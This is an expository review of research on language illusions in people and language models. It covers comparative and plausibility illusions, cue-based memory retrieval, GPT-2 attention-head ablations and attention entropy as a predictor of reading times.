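People sometimes accept sentences that they should reject. For example, "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until one tries to say what it compares. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) proposes that people combine the words they see with expectations about what a speaker is likely to mean, so they accept a faulty sentence when it resembles a sensible one.

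Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and a 2022 version of GPT-3 on three such illusions, with 32 items each. A model showed the illusion if it scored the misleading sentence as significantly better than a control that people readily reject. The scores were the surprisal of a critical word and the perplexity of the sentence, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per word.

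| Misleading sentence | What is wrong | Illusion by perplexity | Illusion by surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More teenagers have used Tiktok than I have | The comparison makes no sense | BERT, RoBERTa | None |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored | It literally means that all head injuries can be ignored | None | RoBERTa, GPT-3 |
| The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear | "Ever" needs a negation, and "no" is in the wrong clause | None | All four |

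No model showed all three illusions on either score. The models came closest to people on the third, which depends on sentence structure, but they also showed it when "didn't" or "never" replaced "no", and those words don't produce the illusion in people. The absence of an illusion also doesn't show that a model processed the literal meaning correctly. When the researchers changed the head injury sentence to end in "too trivial to not be ignored", all four models gave better scores to the implausible versions than to the plausible ones.

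Newer models do better on the head injury sentences than people. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, asked people and 31 models questions such as "Can you ignore head injuries?", where the literal answer is yes. People answered 28 per cent correctly, GPT-5 (2025) 83 per cent, and the 11-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 (2024) 33 per cent. People saw each word for 0.4 seconds, could not look back and had five seconds to answer, and late answers counted as wrong. The models had the whole sentence available, so the difference in conditions may explain part of GPT-5's lead.

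*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 (2025) wrote much longer chains of reasoning for comparative illusions, such as "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did", than for control sentences. People also read such sentences more slowly. But the model may have written more because it detected the fault, so the longer chains do not show that it fell for the illusion.

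## The retrieval account of plausibility effects, tested on GPT-2

Readers can also miss an absurdity because of a noun that has no grammatical connection with the verb. Cunnings and Sturt (2018), in *Retrieval interference and semantic interpretation*, recorded eye movements over sentences like "Sue remembered the letter that the butler with the cup accidentally shattered". Nobody can shatter a letter, but people spent less time on "shattered" when the butler had a cup than when he had a tie. Under surprisal theory, the difference would come from what readers expected before the verb. Cunnings and Sturt argue that it arises at the verb, when readers search their memory of the sentence for the thing that broke. Ryu (2023), in *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models*, ran the same sentences through GPT-2 and looked for the parts of the model responsible for the effect.

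### How "cup" can take the place of "letter"

An English object usually follows its verb, but in these sentences it comes first, so a reader who reaches "shattered" has to retrieve an earlier noun from memory. Cue-based retrieval theory describes how readers do this. This kind of retrieval is different from the lexical retrieval linked to the N400.

1. The reader stores each noun in working memory as a bundle of features. "Plate" is a direct object and shatterable. "Cup" is shatterable but not a direct object.
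2. "Shattered" has no object after it, so it triggers a search with two cues, direct object and shatterable.
3. The search compares the cues with all the stored nouns at once, and each match makes a noun more active.
4. The reader recovers the most active noun and takes it as the object. Activation fluctuates at random, so the best match does not always win.

The experiment crossed two objects with two distractors. The table shows how many cues each noun matches and the mean total time readers spent on "shattered" in two experiments.

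| Object and distractor | Cues matched by the object | Cues matched by the distractor | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plate, cup | 2 | 1 | 337 ms | 348 ms |
| plate, tie | 2 | 0 | 343 ms | 342 ms |
| letter, cup | 1 | 1 | 400 ms | 396 ms |
| letter, tie | 1 | 0 | 450 ms | 473 ms |

"Plate" matches both cues, so it should nearly always be retrieved, whatever the distractor is. "Letter" and "cup" match one cue each, so chance decides which is retrieved. A reader who retrieves "cup" thinks the butler shattered a cup and notices nothing odd. When the distractor is "tie", "letter" has no real competitor, and the reader notices the absurdity. The distractor should therefore matter mainly when the true object is implausible, a pattern statisticians call an interaction.

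The theory also allows the distractor a small effect in plausible sentences, but in the opposite direction. In the version by Lewis and Vasishth (2005), some activation spreads to "cup" and slows the retrieval of "plate". Cunnings and Sturt cite an estimate from 184 readers of a comparable slowdown in subject–verb agreement, which was 9 milliseconds. Their own experiments were probably too small to detect an effect of that size.

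### The reading times

Each experiment had 48 readers and 32 sets of sentences. Raters had confirmed beforehand that the distractors differed as intended. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave sentences in which the butler shattered the cup an average of 6.35, and those in which he shattered the tie an average of 1.81. Emphasis makes words easier to remember, so the second experiment emphasised the object ("What Sue remembered was the letter") to see whether this would protect "letter" from competition, but it did not.

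The results match the prediction. In implausible sentences, readers spent less time on the verb with "cup", by 50 milliseconds in the first experiment and 77 in the second. In plausible sentences, the difference was 6 milliseconds in both experiments, but in opposite directions. Cunnings and Sturt tested the interaction on the verb and the next three words together and found it significant in both experiments (p = 0.022 and 0.012).

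The size of the saving is also about what a tie between two nouns would predict. Readers saved 50 of a possible 107 milliseconds in the first experiment and 77 of a possible 131 in the second. If every mistaken recovery of "cup" made the verb as easy as it is in a plausible sentence, readers would have picked "cup" about half the time. The averages are too noisy for this to be more than a rough check.

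The distractor seems to act fairly late. First-pass times on the verb ranged only from 250 to 270 milliseconds across conditions, and the interaction appeared in total time, which includes rereading. It also appeared in go-past time, but only in the second experiment. Cunnings and Sturt draw no firm conclusion about timing.

The account has an awkward consequence, which they acknowledge. A reader who sees "plate" can't know that a verb about shattering will follow. For "shatterable" to help retrieve the noun, the reader must already have stored it with the noun, along with every other property that a later verb might use as a cue. Perhaps people store only a few core properties, but "shatterable" is unlikely to be one of them.

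### Replications with people

*Semantic Attraction in Sentence Comprehension* (Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg, 2022) used a judgement task instead of eye tracking. Participants memorised a verb such as "cuts", read a fragment such as "The drawer with the knife", and decided whether the verb could come next. The right answer was always no, but each person did only one critical trial, so they could not learn this. In three experiments with 1,072, 1,426 and 2,454 people, 73, 67 and 70 per cent correctly rejected the verb when the fragment mentioned a handle, compared with 45, 43 and 39 per cent when it mentioned a knife. The third experiment put an adverb before the verb, which ruled out reading "knife cuts" as a compound noun.

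These effects were about as large as those of a better-known agreement error, in which people accept "The drawer with the handles open" because "handles" is plural. Cue-based retrieval predicts this similarity because it treats number and meaning as the same kind of cue. Theories specific to agreement errors do not predict that a verb's meaning could have similar effects.

Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg also simulated the task with the Lewis and Vasishth model, in which the probability of retrieving a noun is

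$$P(\text{retrieval}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\tau - A)/s}}$$

Here $A$ is the noun's activation, $\tau$ is a threshold and $s$ is the amount of random noise. With a threshold of 1 and noise of 0.5, a noun with activation 0.5 has a 27 per cent chance of being retrieved, and one with activation 1.5 has a 73 per cent chance. The researchers assumed that people accept the verb whenever they retrieve any noun. "Knife" matches more cues than "handle", so it raises the rate of wrong acceptances.

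With its usual threshold, the model always retrieved something, so it would never have rejected a verb. The researchers tried 130 combinations of threshold and noise and found one whose predictions fell within the uncertainty of the human data in six of eight conditions. Its noise value was the highest they tried and exceeded an earlier estimate for people with aphasia, and they call this value implausible. The direction of the effect is better evidence for the theory than this fit, because no combination predicted that a matching distractor would help people reject the verb.

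Cunnings and Sturt (2023), in *Illusions of plausibility in adjuncts and co-ordination*, tested other constructions in two eye-tracking experiments with 48 people each and two self-paced reading experiments with 192 each. They again found illusions of plausibility, though less clearly in co-ordinated phrases than in adjuncts. The effect is therefore fairly well established in people.

### Four models at the verb

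Ryu calculated surprisal at the verb with BERT (2018), RoBERTa (2019), ALBERT (2019) and GPT-2 (2019), using a version of each with 144 attention heads. The sentences came from the 2018 eye-tracking study, excluding sets in which the tokenizer split a critical word. The figures below are in bits, with standard errors in brackets. A positive effect means higher surprisal when the noun is implausible.

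| Model | Effect of the true object | Effect of the distractor | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.10 (1.38) | 1.03 (1.38) | 0.17 (1.95) |
| RoBERTa | 4.11 (1.83) | 0.06 (1.83) | 0.76 (2.59) |
| ALBERT | 0.55 (1.77) | 0.87 (1.77) | 0.11 (2.50) |
| GPT-2 | 4.81 (0.84) | 1.57 (0.84) | 0.89 (1.19) |

In GPT-2, an effect of 4.81 bits means that "shattered" was about 28 times as probable after "plate" as after "letter". This effect was significant (p < 0.001). The distractor effect of 1.57 bits, a factor of 3, was marginal (p = 0.06), and the interaction was not significant (p = 0.46).

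Ryu concludes that GPT-2 resembles people most closely, and suggests this is because it processes text from left to right, while the other three models use the words on both sides. The comparison supports this only weakly. RoBERTa's object effect was nearly as large as GPT-2's and also significant, and Ryu did not test whether the models differed. GPT-2 stands out mainly because its estimates are more precise.

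The lack of a significant interaction matters more, because the interaction is the retrieval account's distinctive prediction. Without it, the results show only that a breakable distractor makes "shattered" somewhat more likely for GPT-2. But the data don't rule out an interaction. If it were as large relative to the object effect as it is in people, it would be about 2 bits (44/107 of 4.81). The 95 per cent interval for the estimate runs from about −1.4 to 3.2 bits, which includes both that value and zero. Ryu points out that the trend was in the same direction as in people and that a larger sample might reveal an interaction.

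The analysis could also have been more sensitive. The four versions of a sentence share a verb, and some verbs are far more surprising than others in every version. Ryu's regression had no term for the sentence set, so those differences ended up in the error. The standard error of GPT-2's interaction is also √2 times that of the other two effects, as happens when a regression estimates each effect with the other noun held at one setting. The 1.57 bits would then be the distractor's effect in only one kind of sentence, either plausible or implausible, and the trend implies an effect of 2.46 or 0.68 bits in the other kind.

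### The search for plausibility heads

When GPT-2 processes a token, each attention head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and passes on a blend of information from them. Ryu wanted to know which heads favour the noun that suits the verb. For each head, the measure was the share of comparisons in which the verb gave more weight to the plausible noun than to the implausible one:

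$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big[\text{Attn}(\text{plausible}_j, \text{verb}_j) > \text{Attn}(\text{implausible}_j, \text{verb}_j)\big]$$

The bracket counts as 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it does not, and $k$ is the number of sentence sets. A head unrelated to plausibility should score about 50 per cent. Ryu kept the heads that scored above 70 per cent both for true objects ("plate" over "letter") and for distractors ("cup" over "tie"). The cutoff was Ryu's own choice. The qualifying heads were spread over ten of the twelve layers, and two reached 95 per cent. Ryu counts eighteen heads but lists nineteen, so it is not entirely clear which ones the later experiments removed.

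Ryu tested 144 heads on at most 32 sentence sets without correcting for the number of tests, which raises the risk of false positives. Requiring a head to pass for both kinds of noun reduces that risk considerably. With 25 sets, a head that chose at random would pass for one kind about 2 per cent of the time and for both about once in 2,000 tries. Chance alone should therefore produce no such heads, or perhaps one, so nearly all of the eighteen or nineteen probably do favour nouns that suit the verb. Their exact scores are less trustworthy, because Ryu picked the heads for scoring well and did not check them on new sentences.

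It is less clear what the heads detect. The search required heads to respond to "cup" as well as "plate", so it selected heads that are insensitive to who did what to whom. It also could not distinguish heads that detect which objects can break from heads that respond only to words that often occur near "shattered".

There is also a timing problem. GPT-2 computes the probability of "shattered" while processing the previous word, "accidentally", so the weights a head assigns at "shattered" can only influence predictions about later words. Ryu therefore selected heads for something they do after the verb's surprisal is fixed. These heads may still affect that surprisal through what they do at earlier words, but the accuracy score doesn't measure this. This could explain why a head's accuracy was a poor predictor of how much removing it mattered, which surprised Ryu.

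### What happened when Ryu removed heads

Ryu next ablated heads by setting their attention values to zero and recalculated surprisal at the verb. For comparison, Ryu did the same with 100 random sets of eighteen heads and averaged the surprisals.

| Version of GPT-2 | Effect of the true object | Effect of the distractor | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4.81 bits | 1.57 (p = 0.06) | 0.89 |
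| Without the selected heads | 0.77 (p = 0.15) | 0.71 (p = 0.19) | 0.06 |
| Without eighteen random heads | 2.40 (p < 0.001) | 1.70 (p < 0.05) | 0.73 |
| Without head (0, 10) only | 1.29 (p < 0.05) | 1.40 (p < 0.05) | not reported |

Ryu reads the first three rows as evidence that the selected heads are responsible for GPT-2's sensitivity to plausibility. These heads do seem to matter more than average ones, but removing eighteen random heads already halved the effect of the true object. Removing the selected heads reduced the effect by 4.04 bits and removing random heads reduced it by 2.41, so at most 1.63 bits, or 40 per cent of the loss, can be specific to the selected set. Ryu did not test whether the remaining effects, 0.77 bits without the selected heads and 2.40 without the random ones, differ significantly. The effect without the selected heads is also not necessarily zero. Its standard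 error is 0.53, so the data are compatible with an effect of up to 1.8 bits.

Much of the damage came from removing one head, (0, 10), which is head 10 in the first layer when both are counted from zero. It was among the selected heads but was not one of the best. Removing the heads one by one, in order of accuracy, reduced the distractor effect gradually, but the effect of the true object dropped sharply when head (0, 10) was removed. Removing this head alone cut the object effect from 4.81 to 1.29 bits. It also raised the verb's surprisal by an average of 2.79 bits across the four conditions, compared with 1.89 bits for removing eighteen random heads.

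To test whether the head specialises in plausibility, Ryu removed each of GPT-2's 144 heads in turn and measured how well the model predicted "The Money Box", a Hans Christian Andersen story of 41 sentences. The average surprisal per word, which Ryu calls perplexity, was 5.47 bits for the intact model and 7.27 bits without head (0, 10). Perplexity as usually defined therefore rose from 44 to 154. For 95 per cent of heads, removal changed the average surprisal by less than 0.1 bits.

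So head (0, 10) serves prediction in general, as Ryu concludes. This weakens the main ablation result, because the selected set included this head. Removing it makes the model predict badly on any text, which leaves little ability to distinguish "plate" from "letter". The random sets only partly control for this, since a random choice of eighteen heads includes (0, 10) just one time in eight. A fairer test would remove the other selected heads, leave (0, 10) in place, and compare the result with random ablations that also leave it in place.

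The evidence for specialised heads is stronger for the distractor effect. Removing random heads or head (0, 10) alone left the effect at 1.70 and 1.40 bits respectively, close to the original 1.57, while removing the whole selected set cut it to 0.71. The standard errors exceed half a bit, so this only weakly suggests specialisation. Even if the heads are specialised, one would expect a word-association mechanism to have heads that respond to "cup" regardless of grammar.

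### Retrieval or association

On the retrieval account, "cup" helps because the reader briefly takes it as the thing that broke. The word might also help simply because cups and shattering often occur together in text. A model trained to predict words will learn this and raise the probability of "shattered" after any mention of a cup. The German experiment with "menu" in an earlier section raised the same worry, that association lowers surprisal for words that make no sense in the sentence.

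If association simply added its effect to that of the true object, "cup" would lower the verb's surprisal as much after "plate" as after "letter". GPT-2's results are consistent with this pattern, which has no interaction. A clear interaction in a language model would count against this simple version of the objection, but it would not establish retrieval. Suppose that a model gave "shattered" a probability of 0.02 whenever the sentence had mentioned something breakable, and 0.002 otherwise. The verb's surprisal would be 5.6 bits for "plate" with "cup", "plate" with "tie" and "letter" with "cup", and 9.0 bits for "letter" with "tie". "Cup" would then lower surprisal after "letter" but not after "plate", which is an interaction, even though the model never retrieves an object.

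Two other groups have looked for the interaction in language models. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Semantic Attraction?* (2023), Cong, Chersoni and colleagues tested three models on all 32 sentence sets from the first 2018 experiment, using regressions with a separate baseline for each set. The table shows how much a plausible distractor lowered the verb's surprisal.

| Model | Implausible sentences | Plausible sentences | p for the interaction |
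|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 (2019, 82 million parameters) | 1.38 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 (2019, 124 million) | 1.12 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| GPT-Neo (2021, 1.3 billion) | 1.32 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

Cong and colleagues conclude that a plausible distractor lowers surprisal whether or not the sentence makes sense. Their results support the retrieval account slightly more than that conclusion suggests, because all three models showed a larger drop in implausible sentences, as people do. The three results are not independent, though, because every model was tested on the same sentences. GPT-2's drop was only twice as large in implausible sentences as in plausible ones, while the drop at the verb in the first human experiment was about eight times as large (50 milliseconds against 6).

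Zeng and Doumas (2024), in *Illusion of Plausibility with Large Language Models*, report the full human pattern in GPT-3 (2020), whose surprisal responded to the distractor only in implausible sentences. GPT-2 showed something like the illusion but matched the human pattern less closely. Zeng and Doumas also looked for attention heads that might be responsible and found promising but non-significant patterns. Together, the two studies suggest that the interaction emerges more clearly in larger models, and that Ryu's smallest GPT-2 was a poor choice for detecting it. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on models from the past two years. The nearest recent work, *When Context Misleads* (2026), examines illusions of coherence in Dutch. Surprisal again matched human behaviour and was significantly linked to reading times.

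Experiments on people can also separate association from plausibility. Shi and Phillips, in *Semantic attraction is selective*, asked 58 people for quick judgements of sentences containing four kinds of distractor. For the verb "tipped", these included "waitress" (often occurs with it), "singer" (plausible but infrequent) and "chair" (implausible). "Singer" misled people about as much as "waitress" did, so how often the words occur together does not seem to drive the illusion. Cruz and Melloni (2026), in *Illusions of Plausibility*, varied how often nouns occur with the verb and reached a different conclusion. Implausible sentences rarely disrupted reading, but people's eventual interpretation was directly linked to both co-occurrence and general plausibility. The question is open for people as well, although neither study supports an explanation from co-occurrence alone.

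Shi and Phillips's second experiment is harder to reconcile with the comparison between people and GPT-2. They asked 96 people to quickly continue sentences that stopped before the verb, such as "She mixed the cocktail that the customer waiting beside the waitress had". People made hardly more errors with "waitress" than with "chair" in its place. In a third experiment, 86 people chose between a sensible verb and the misleading "tipped". They were seldom misled when the sensible verb was expected, such as "ordered", but often when it was unexpected, such as "tried". Shi and Phillips infer that the illusion arises in a late check, after the verb has appeared, and mostly when prediction has failed.

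If so, the likeness between GPT-2 and readers is misleading. Surprisal measures prediction, so the distractor must have influenced GPT-2 before the verb arrived. In people, the same distractor seems to have almost no effect on prediction and to act afterwards. The late timing of the effect in the eye-tracking data also suggests this. The evidence that people's predictions are unaffected comes from one experiment with different sentences, which could have missed a weak effect. Still, a test of the retrieval account on GPT-2 would need to measure something that happens at the verb, such as attention, and relate it directly to reading time. Researchers have built models on that idea, though Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, object that GPT-2's 144 heads would mean 144 retrievals per word, where the theory allows one or two.

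People may also overlook an absurd event for reasons other than retrieval. Stone and Rabovsky (2025), in *The Role of Syntactic and Semantic Cues in Preventing Temporary Illusions*, studied reversed roles in German, as in "the cop that the thief arrested", where the N400 to the verb is sometimes small. Their 74 readers could avoid the illusion when neutral words such as "that evening" delayed the verb, but were less able to when the delay contained "with handcuffs", which strengthens the more typical reading, that the cop arrested the thief. Stone and Rabovsky explain this with the Sentence Gestalt model, in which an uncertain reader tends towards interpreting the sentence as the most typical event. "Cup" could similarly lead readers to imagine a scene in which crockery breaks, without their retrieving "cup" as the object of "shattered".

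## Attention as a model of human memory retrieval

When a language model reaches a verb such as "shattered", each attention head compares the verb with every earlier word and takes information mainly from the words that match best. Cue-based retrieval theory proposes that readers do something similar, retrieving the earlier nouns that best match the verb. Since 2021, some psycholinguists have therefore used attention weights to estimate the memory effort that surprisal may leave out.

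### Queries as cues, keys as features

An attention head converts each word into three lists of numbers. The query determines which earlier words the current word will match, the key determines which later queries will match the word, and the value holds the information that the word passes on. To process word $i$, the head takes the dot product of its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every word so far, and rescales the results into weights that add up to 1:

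$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores moderate. The head's output is the average of all the values, weighted by $a_{ij}$.

Timkey and Linzen, following Ryu and Lewis, map this computation onto the theory. The query corresponds to the verb's retrieval cues, and the keys correspond to the features of nouns in memory. The dot product resembles a noun's activation, since both rise as more features match. The attention weight represents the probability of retrieving that noun. Treating the weight as a probability has some mathematical support. If random noise from a Gumbel distribution is added to each noun's score, the probability that a noun has the highest score equals its attention weight. The match is imperfect because a reader in the theory retrieves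 one noun at a time, whereas a head returns a blend of them all.

Ryu and Lewis measure interference by how widely the weights are spread, which they call attention entropy. Oh and Schuler (2022) adapted the measure to ordinary text by leaving out the current word, rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1, and dividing by the largest entropy possible for that number of words:

$$\text{NAE}_i = -\frac{1}{\log_2(i-1)}\sum_{j<i} p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{m<i} a_{im}}$$

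This normalised attention entropy is 0 when all the weight falls on one word and 1 when every word gets the same weight.

As an invented example, suppose that memory in the butler sentences holds only the object, the distractor and "butler", and that each noun's key has two numbers, one for being a direct object and one for being shatterable. "Plate" is (1, 1), "letter" is (1, 0), "cup" is (0, 1), and "tie" and "butler" are both (0, 0). The query for "shattered" is (2, 2), ignoring the division by $\sqrt{d}$. With "letter" and "cup" in memory, both score 2 and "butler" scores 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 7.39 and 1, so the weights are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The entropy is 1.28 bits, and dividing by the maximum for three nouns (1.58 bits) gives 0.81.

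| Object and distractor | Weight on object | Weight on distractor | Weight on "butler" | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plate, cup | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| plate, tie | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| letter, cup | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| letter, tie | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.61 |

Replacing "tie" with "cup" raises the entropy in both kinds of sentence, but Cunnings and Sturt's readers were faster with "cup" when the object was "letter". Higher entropy therefore doesn't always mean slower reading. Entropy measures competition between nouns, and competition can speed up a reader who would otherwise have noticed something wrong. To predict reading times in such sentences, a theory also has to explain what happens when retrieval goes wrong.

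### Agreement errors in GPT-2

The first test used grammar rather than plausibility. People slow down at "were" in "The slogan on the poster were designed by", but less so if "poster" is replaced by "posters". Cue-based retrieval explains this the same way it explains the shattered letter example. "Were" provides two retrieval cues, subject and plural. "Slogan" matches the subject cue and "posters" matches the plural cue, and a reader who retrieves "posters" misses the error. A probabilistic grammar like Hale's predicts no difference, because "posters" is not the subject.

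Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, found that GPT-2's surprisal at the verb reproduced the human speed-up. They also identified attention heads that specialise in linking a verb to its subject, and that spread their attention more widely when a similar distractor was present. The evidence for reflexive pronouns, such as "themselves", was weaker. GPT-2 learned its queries and keys only by predicting the next word, whereas earlier implementations of the theory had to be given a list of cues such as "plural".

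In later work, Ryu and Lewis used 120 sentences from the experiments in a review of human interference studies. The results for their subject–verb head and for surprisal look like this:

| Sentence | Compared with | Readers | Surprisal at the verb | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slogan on the posters were | The slogan on the poster were | Faster | Lower | Different |
| The slogan on the poster was | The slogan on the posters was | No reliable difference | No difference | Different |

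Surprisal matches readers' behaviour in both rows. Entropy also changes in the grammatical sentences, where retrieval theory predicts a slowdown that people do not reliably show. Ryu and Lewis reply that the entropy difference is small when it is calculated over all heads instead of only the specialised one. That makes the mismatch with readers less serious, but it also means the clearest evidence of interference comes from a head chosen for its behaviour on this construction.

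GPT-2 may have learned the distractor effect from agreement errors in its training text. Ryu and Lewis did a preliminary check of this. The distractor changed GPT-2's surprisal by about 3 bits, a factor of 8 in probability. In their text sample, erroneous verbs followed a matching distractor only about twice as often as a non-matching one, which would produce a difference of 1 bit. Errors in the training text could therefore explain about a third of the effect.

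### Memory for prediction

Ryu and Lewis developed these ideas into a theory of sentence processing in *Memory for Prediction*, published in the *Journal of Memory and Language* in 2025. The results given here are from an earlier conference presentation, *Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval* (Ryu and Lewis, 2022), which describes a transformer as a cue-based memory system that has adapted to prediction. Interference between similar words comes with the ability to generalise from one to another. Ryu and Lewis suggest that this interference affects reading in two ways. It distorts expectations, which changes surprisal and so the time needed to identify a word. It also makes retrieval more diffuse, and the reader may respond by slowing eye movements or key presses until retrieval settles.

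If surprisal and attention entropy reflect different sources of reading difficulty, each should predict reading times when the regression includes the other. Ryu and Lewis tested this on the Natural Stories corpus, which has self-paced reading times for 485 sentences. Surprisal predicted the time spent on the current word and the next one, whereas entropy, calculated over all heads, predicted only the time on the next one. This fits the idea that readers identify a word before they connect it to earlier words.

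Attention entropy is most likely to improve on surprisal in relative clauses, where surprisal predicts difficulty at the wrong word. "The senator that the reporter attacked" is harder to read than "The senator that attacked the reporter", mostly at "attacked". In the first phrase, GPT-2's surprisal was higher at the second "the", which reveals the rarer kind of clause, and about equal at the verb. Its attention entropy was lower at "the" and higher at the verb, as the reading times would suggest. GPT-2's surprisal also differed by about 2 bits between two kinds of garden-path sentence whose difference in difficulty earlier neural networks had failed to predict.

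Lewis's group has since extended the approach to eye movements. Sutton reports in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind* that a transformer's retrieval patterns predict how long people look at particular words, although nobody trained the model to do this.

Brain recordings support the proposed order of events, though the evidence comes from a different kind of model. Low, Dunagan and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dissociation of Syntactic Disambiguation and Memory Retrieval during Sentence Processing*, reanalysed recordings of the brain's magnetic fields from 12 people listening to an audiobook. Surprisal from a grammatical parser predicted the signal between 300 and 500 milliseconds after a word. Normalised attention entropy, from a model that retrieves a word for each grammatical link, predicted it between 750 and 850 milliseconds. The late window is compatible with the eye-tracking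 results for "cup", which appeared mainly in rereading. But surprisal and entropy came from two separate models, so the study doesn't show that a transformer's own attention follows the same time course.

Evidence from Mandarin gives less support to the idea that a transformer already combines expectation with memory. In *Transformer language models partly predict retrieval interference effects*, Tung and Brennan (2022) studied sentences that omit a noun, which readers must recover from earlier text. Interference affected the P600, and the size of this effect depended on how predictable the missing noun was. GPT-2's surprisal did not reproduce that dependence.

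### One head instead of 144

Timkey and Linzen built a simple recurrent network with a single attention head, so it retrieves once per word instead of 144 times like GPT-2. The network's running summary is deliberately poor at holding information over long distances, so the model has to rely on attention for that. The head can attend only to earlier words, because in the theory the current word is already active and needs no retrieval.

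They trained fifteen copies on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Five copies learned only to predict the next word, and ten also learned to label each word's grammatical category. On a set of about 17,000 verbs, all fifteen copies gave the most weight to the verb's subject more often than chance, and the grammatical training increased how often they did so. The copies predicted text about as well as established recurrent networks of similar size.

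The main test used the sentence fragments from Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg's third experiment, in which people judged whether "cuts" could follow "The drawer with the knife really". Timkey and Linzen's linking hypothesis is that people notice the problem when they retrieve the true subject $s$, and miss it when they retrieve the other noun $n$. The predicted share of people who reject the verb $v$ is therefore

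$$\text{RelAttn}(v,s) = \frac{\text{Attn}(v,s)}{\text{Attn}(v,s) + \text{Attn}(v,n)}$$

Applying the rule to the invented weights above, with the object in place of the subject, gives 0.50 for "letter" with "cup" and 0.88 for "letter" with "tie". The rule therefore correctly predicts the direction of the plausibility illusion, which entropy alone does not. It also has no free parameters, whereas Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg had to fit a threshold and noise.

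The effects were also in the expected direction. The word "knife" lowered relative attention to "drawer" when the verb was "cuts", and the plural "handles" did the same when the verb was "open". When a verb violated both meaning and agreement, the effects of the two kinds of distractor added together, as they do in people.

However, the sizes did not match the human data. Without a matching distractor, people rejected the verb 75 to 90 per cent of the time, while relative attention ranged only from 0.53 to 0.56. The head spread its weight over many earlier words instead of concentrating on the subject, and nothing in its training discouraged this. Relative attention also predicted a smaller effect for meaning than for agreement, although people showed no such difference. The model's surprisal and GPT-2's both did better on this point. The attention measure follows the theory more closely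 than surprisal does, but it fits the judgements less well. Timkey and Linzen suggest that violated expectations may explain semantic illusions better than retrieval interference.

Their analysis of GPT-2 shows why the number of heads matters. One of the heads Ryu and Lewis identified showed interference from agreement but not from meaning, and another showed the reverse. A researcher who studied only one of these heads would conclude that GPT-2 lacks either the plausibility illusion or the agreement illusion, depending on the head chosen. Averaging the heads would avoid this choice, but the theory doesn't specify how much weight each should get.

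### Retrieving words or phrases

In cue-based retrieval theory, memory usually holds phrases, whereas a transformer stores each token separately. The difference could matter in a sentence such as "The worker was surprised that the resident who said that the warehouse was dangerous was complaining about the investigation". At "was complaining", the reader must retrieve "the resident". People read this verb more slowly than when the relative clause is "who was living near the dangerous warehouse", presumably because "warehouse" competes with "resident" only when it is also a subject.

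Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025), in *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, compared an ordinary transformer with a Transformer Grammar, which generates a sentence together with its phrase structure. When the grammar model closes a phrase such as "the blue bird", it compresses the phrase into one vector, and later words can attend only to that vector. Both models had 252 million parameters and were trained on 42 million tokens of newspaper text. The researchers calculated normalised attention entropy in the top layer and used it to predict about 725,000 reading times from the Natural Stories corpus. Their baseline included surprisal from both models, word frequency and position in the sentence.

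| Entropy of attention over | Gain in log-likelihood | Effect on the current word, per standard deviation | Effect on the next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases (Transformer Grammar) | 96.3 | 2.9 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Words (ordinary transformer) | 35.2 | 1.8 ms | 0.3 ms, significant in one of three training runs |

Each kind of entropy improved the prediction even when the regression included the other. Phrase-based entropy was the better predictor at several kinds of verb, where the reader has to find a subject. Word-based entropy was better only at possessive pronouns such as "her", perhaps because the person referred to is often inside a phrase that the grammar model has already compressed. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that people keep two kinds of memory, one of phrases and one of word sequences. To check whether the effect of entropy came only from memories fading with distance, they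 added a measure of how far back a phrase lies, and the effect barely changed.

The case for phrases is reasonable but has gaps. The researchers gave the grammar model the correct structure of each sentence, which a reader partway through does not yet know. When they used ten candidate structures from a parser instead, the gains fell to 76.6 and 28.0, with phrases still well ahead. Compression may matter little, because a version of the grammar model that attended to individual words and brackets gained 86.3 against 96.1 for the full version, and results varied by more than that difference between training runs.

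The effects are also small compared with those of surprisal. Adding the ordinary transformer's surprisal to a baseline that included entropy improved the log-likelihood by 299, about three times the gain from phrase-based entropy and slightly more than the 265 from the grammar model's surprisal. In *Investigating Psychometric Predictive Power of Syntactic Attention* (Yoshida, Sugimoto and Oseki, 2025), however, surprisal from another grammar-based model fitted reading times better than an ordinary transformer's. So far, the advantage of phrases therefore seems more consistent in retrieval than in prediction.

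The timing of the effect is also uncertain. On the same corpus, Ryu and Lewis found that entropy affected reading only at the next word, whereas Yoshida and colleagues found its main effect at the current word. The studies used different models and different versions of the measure, so the delay that Ryu and Lewis attributed to memory may not be robust.

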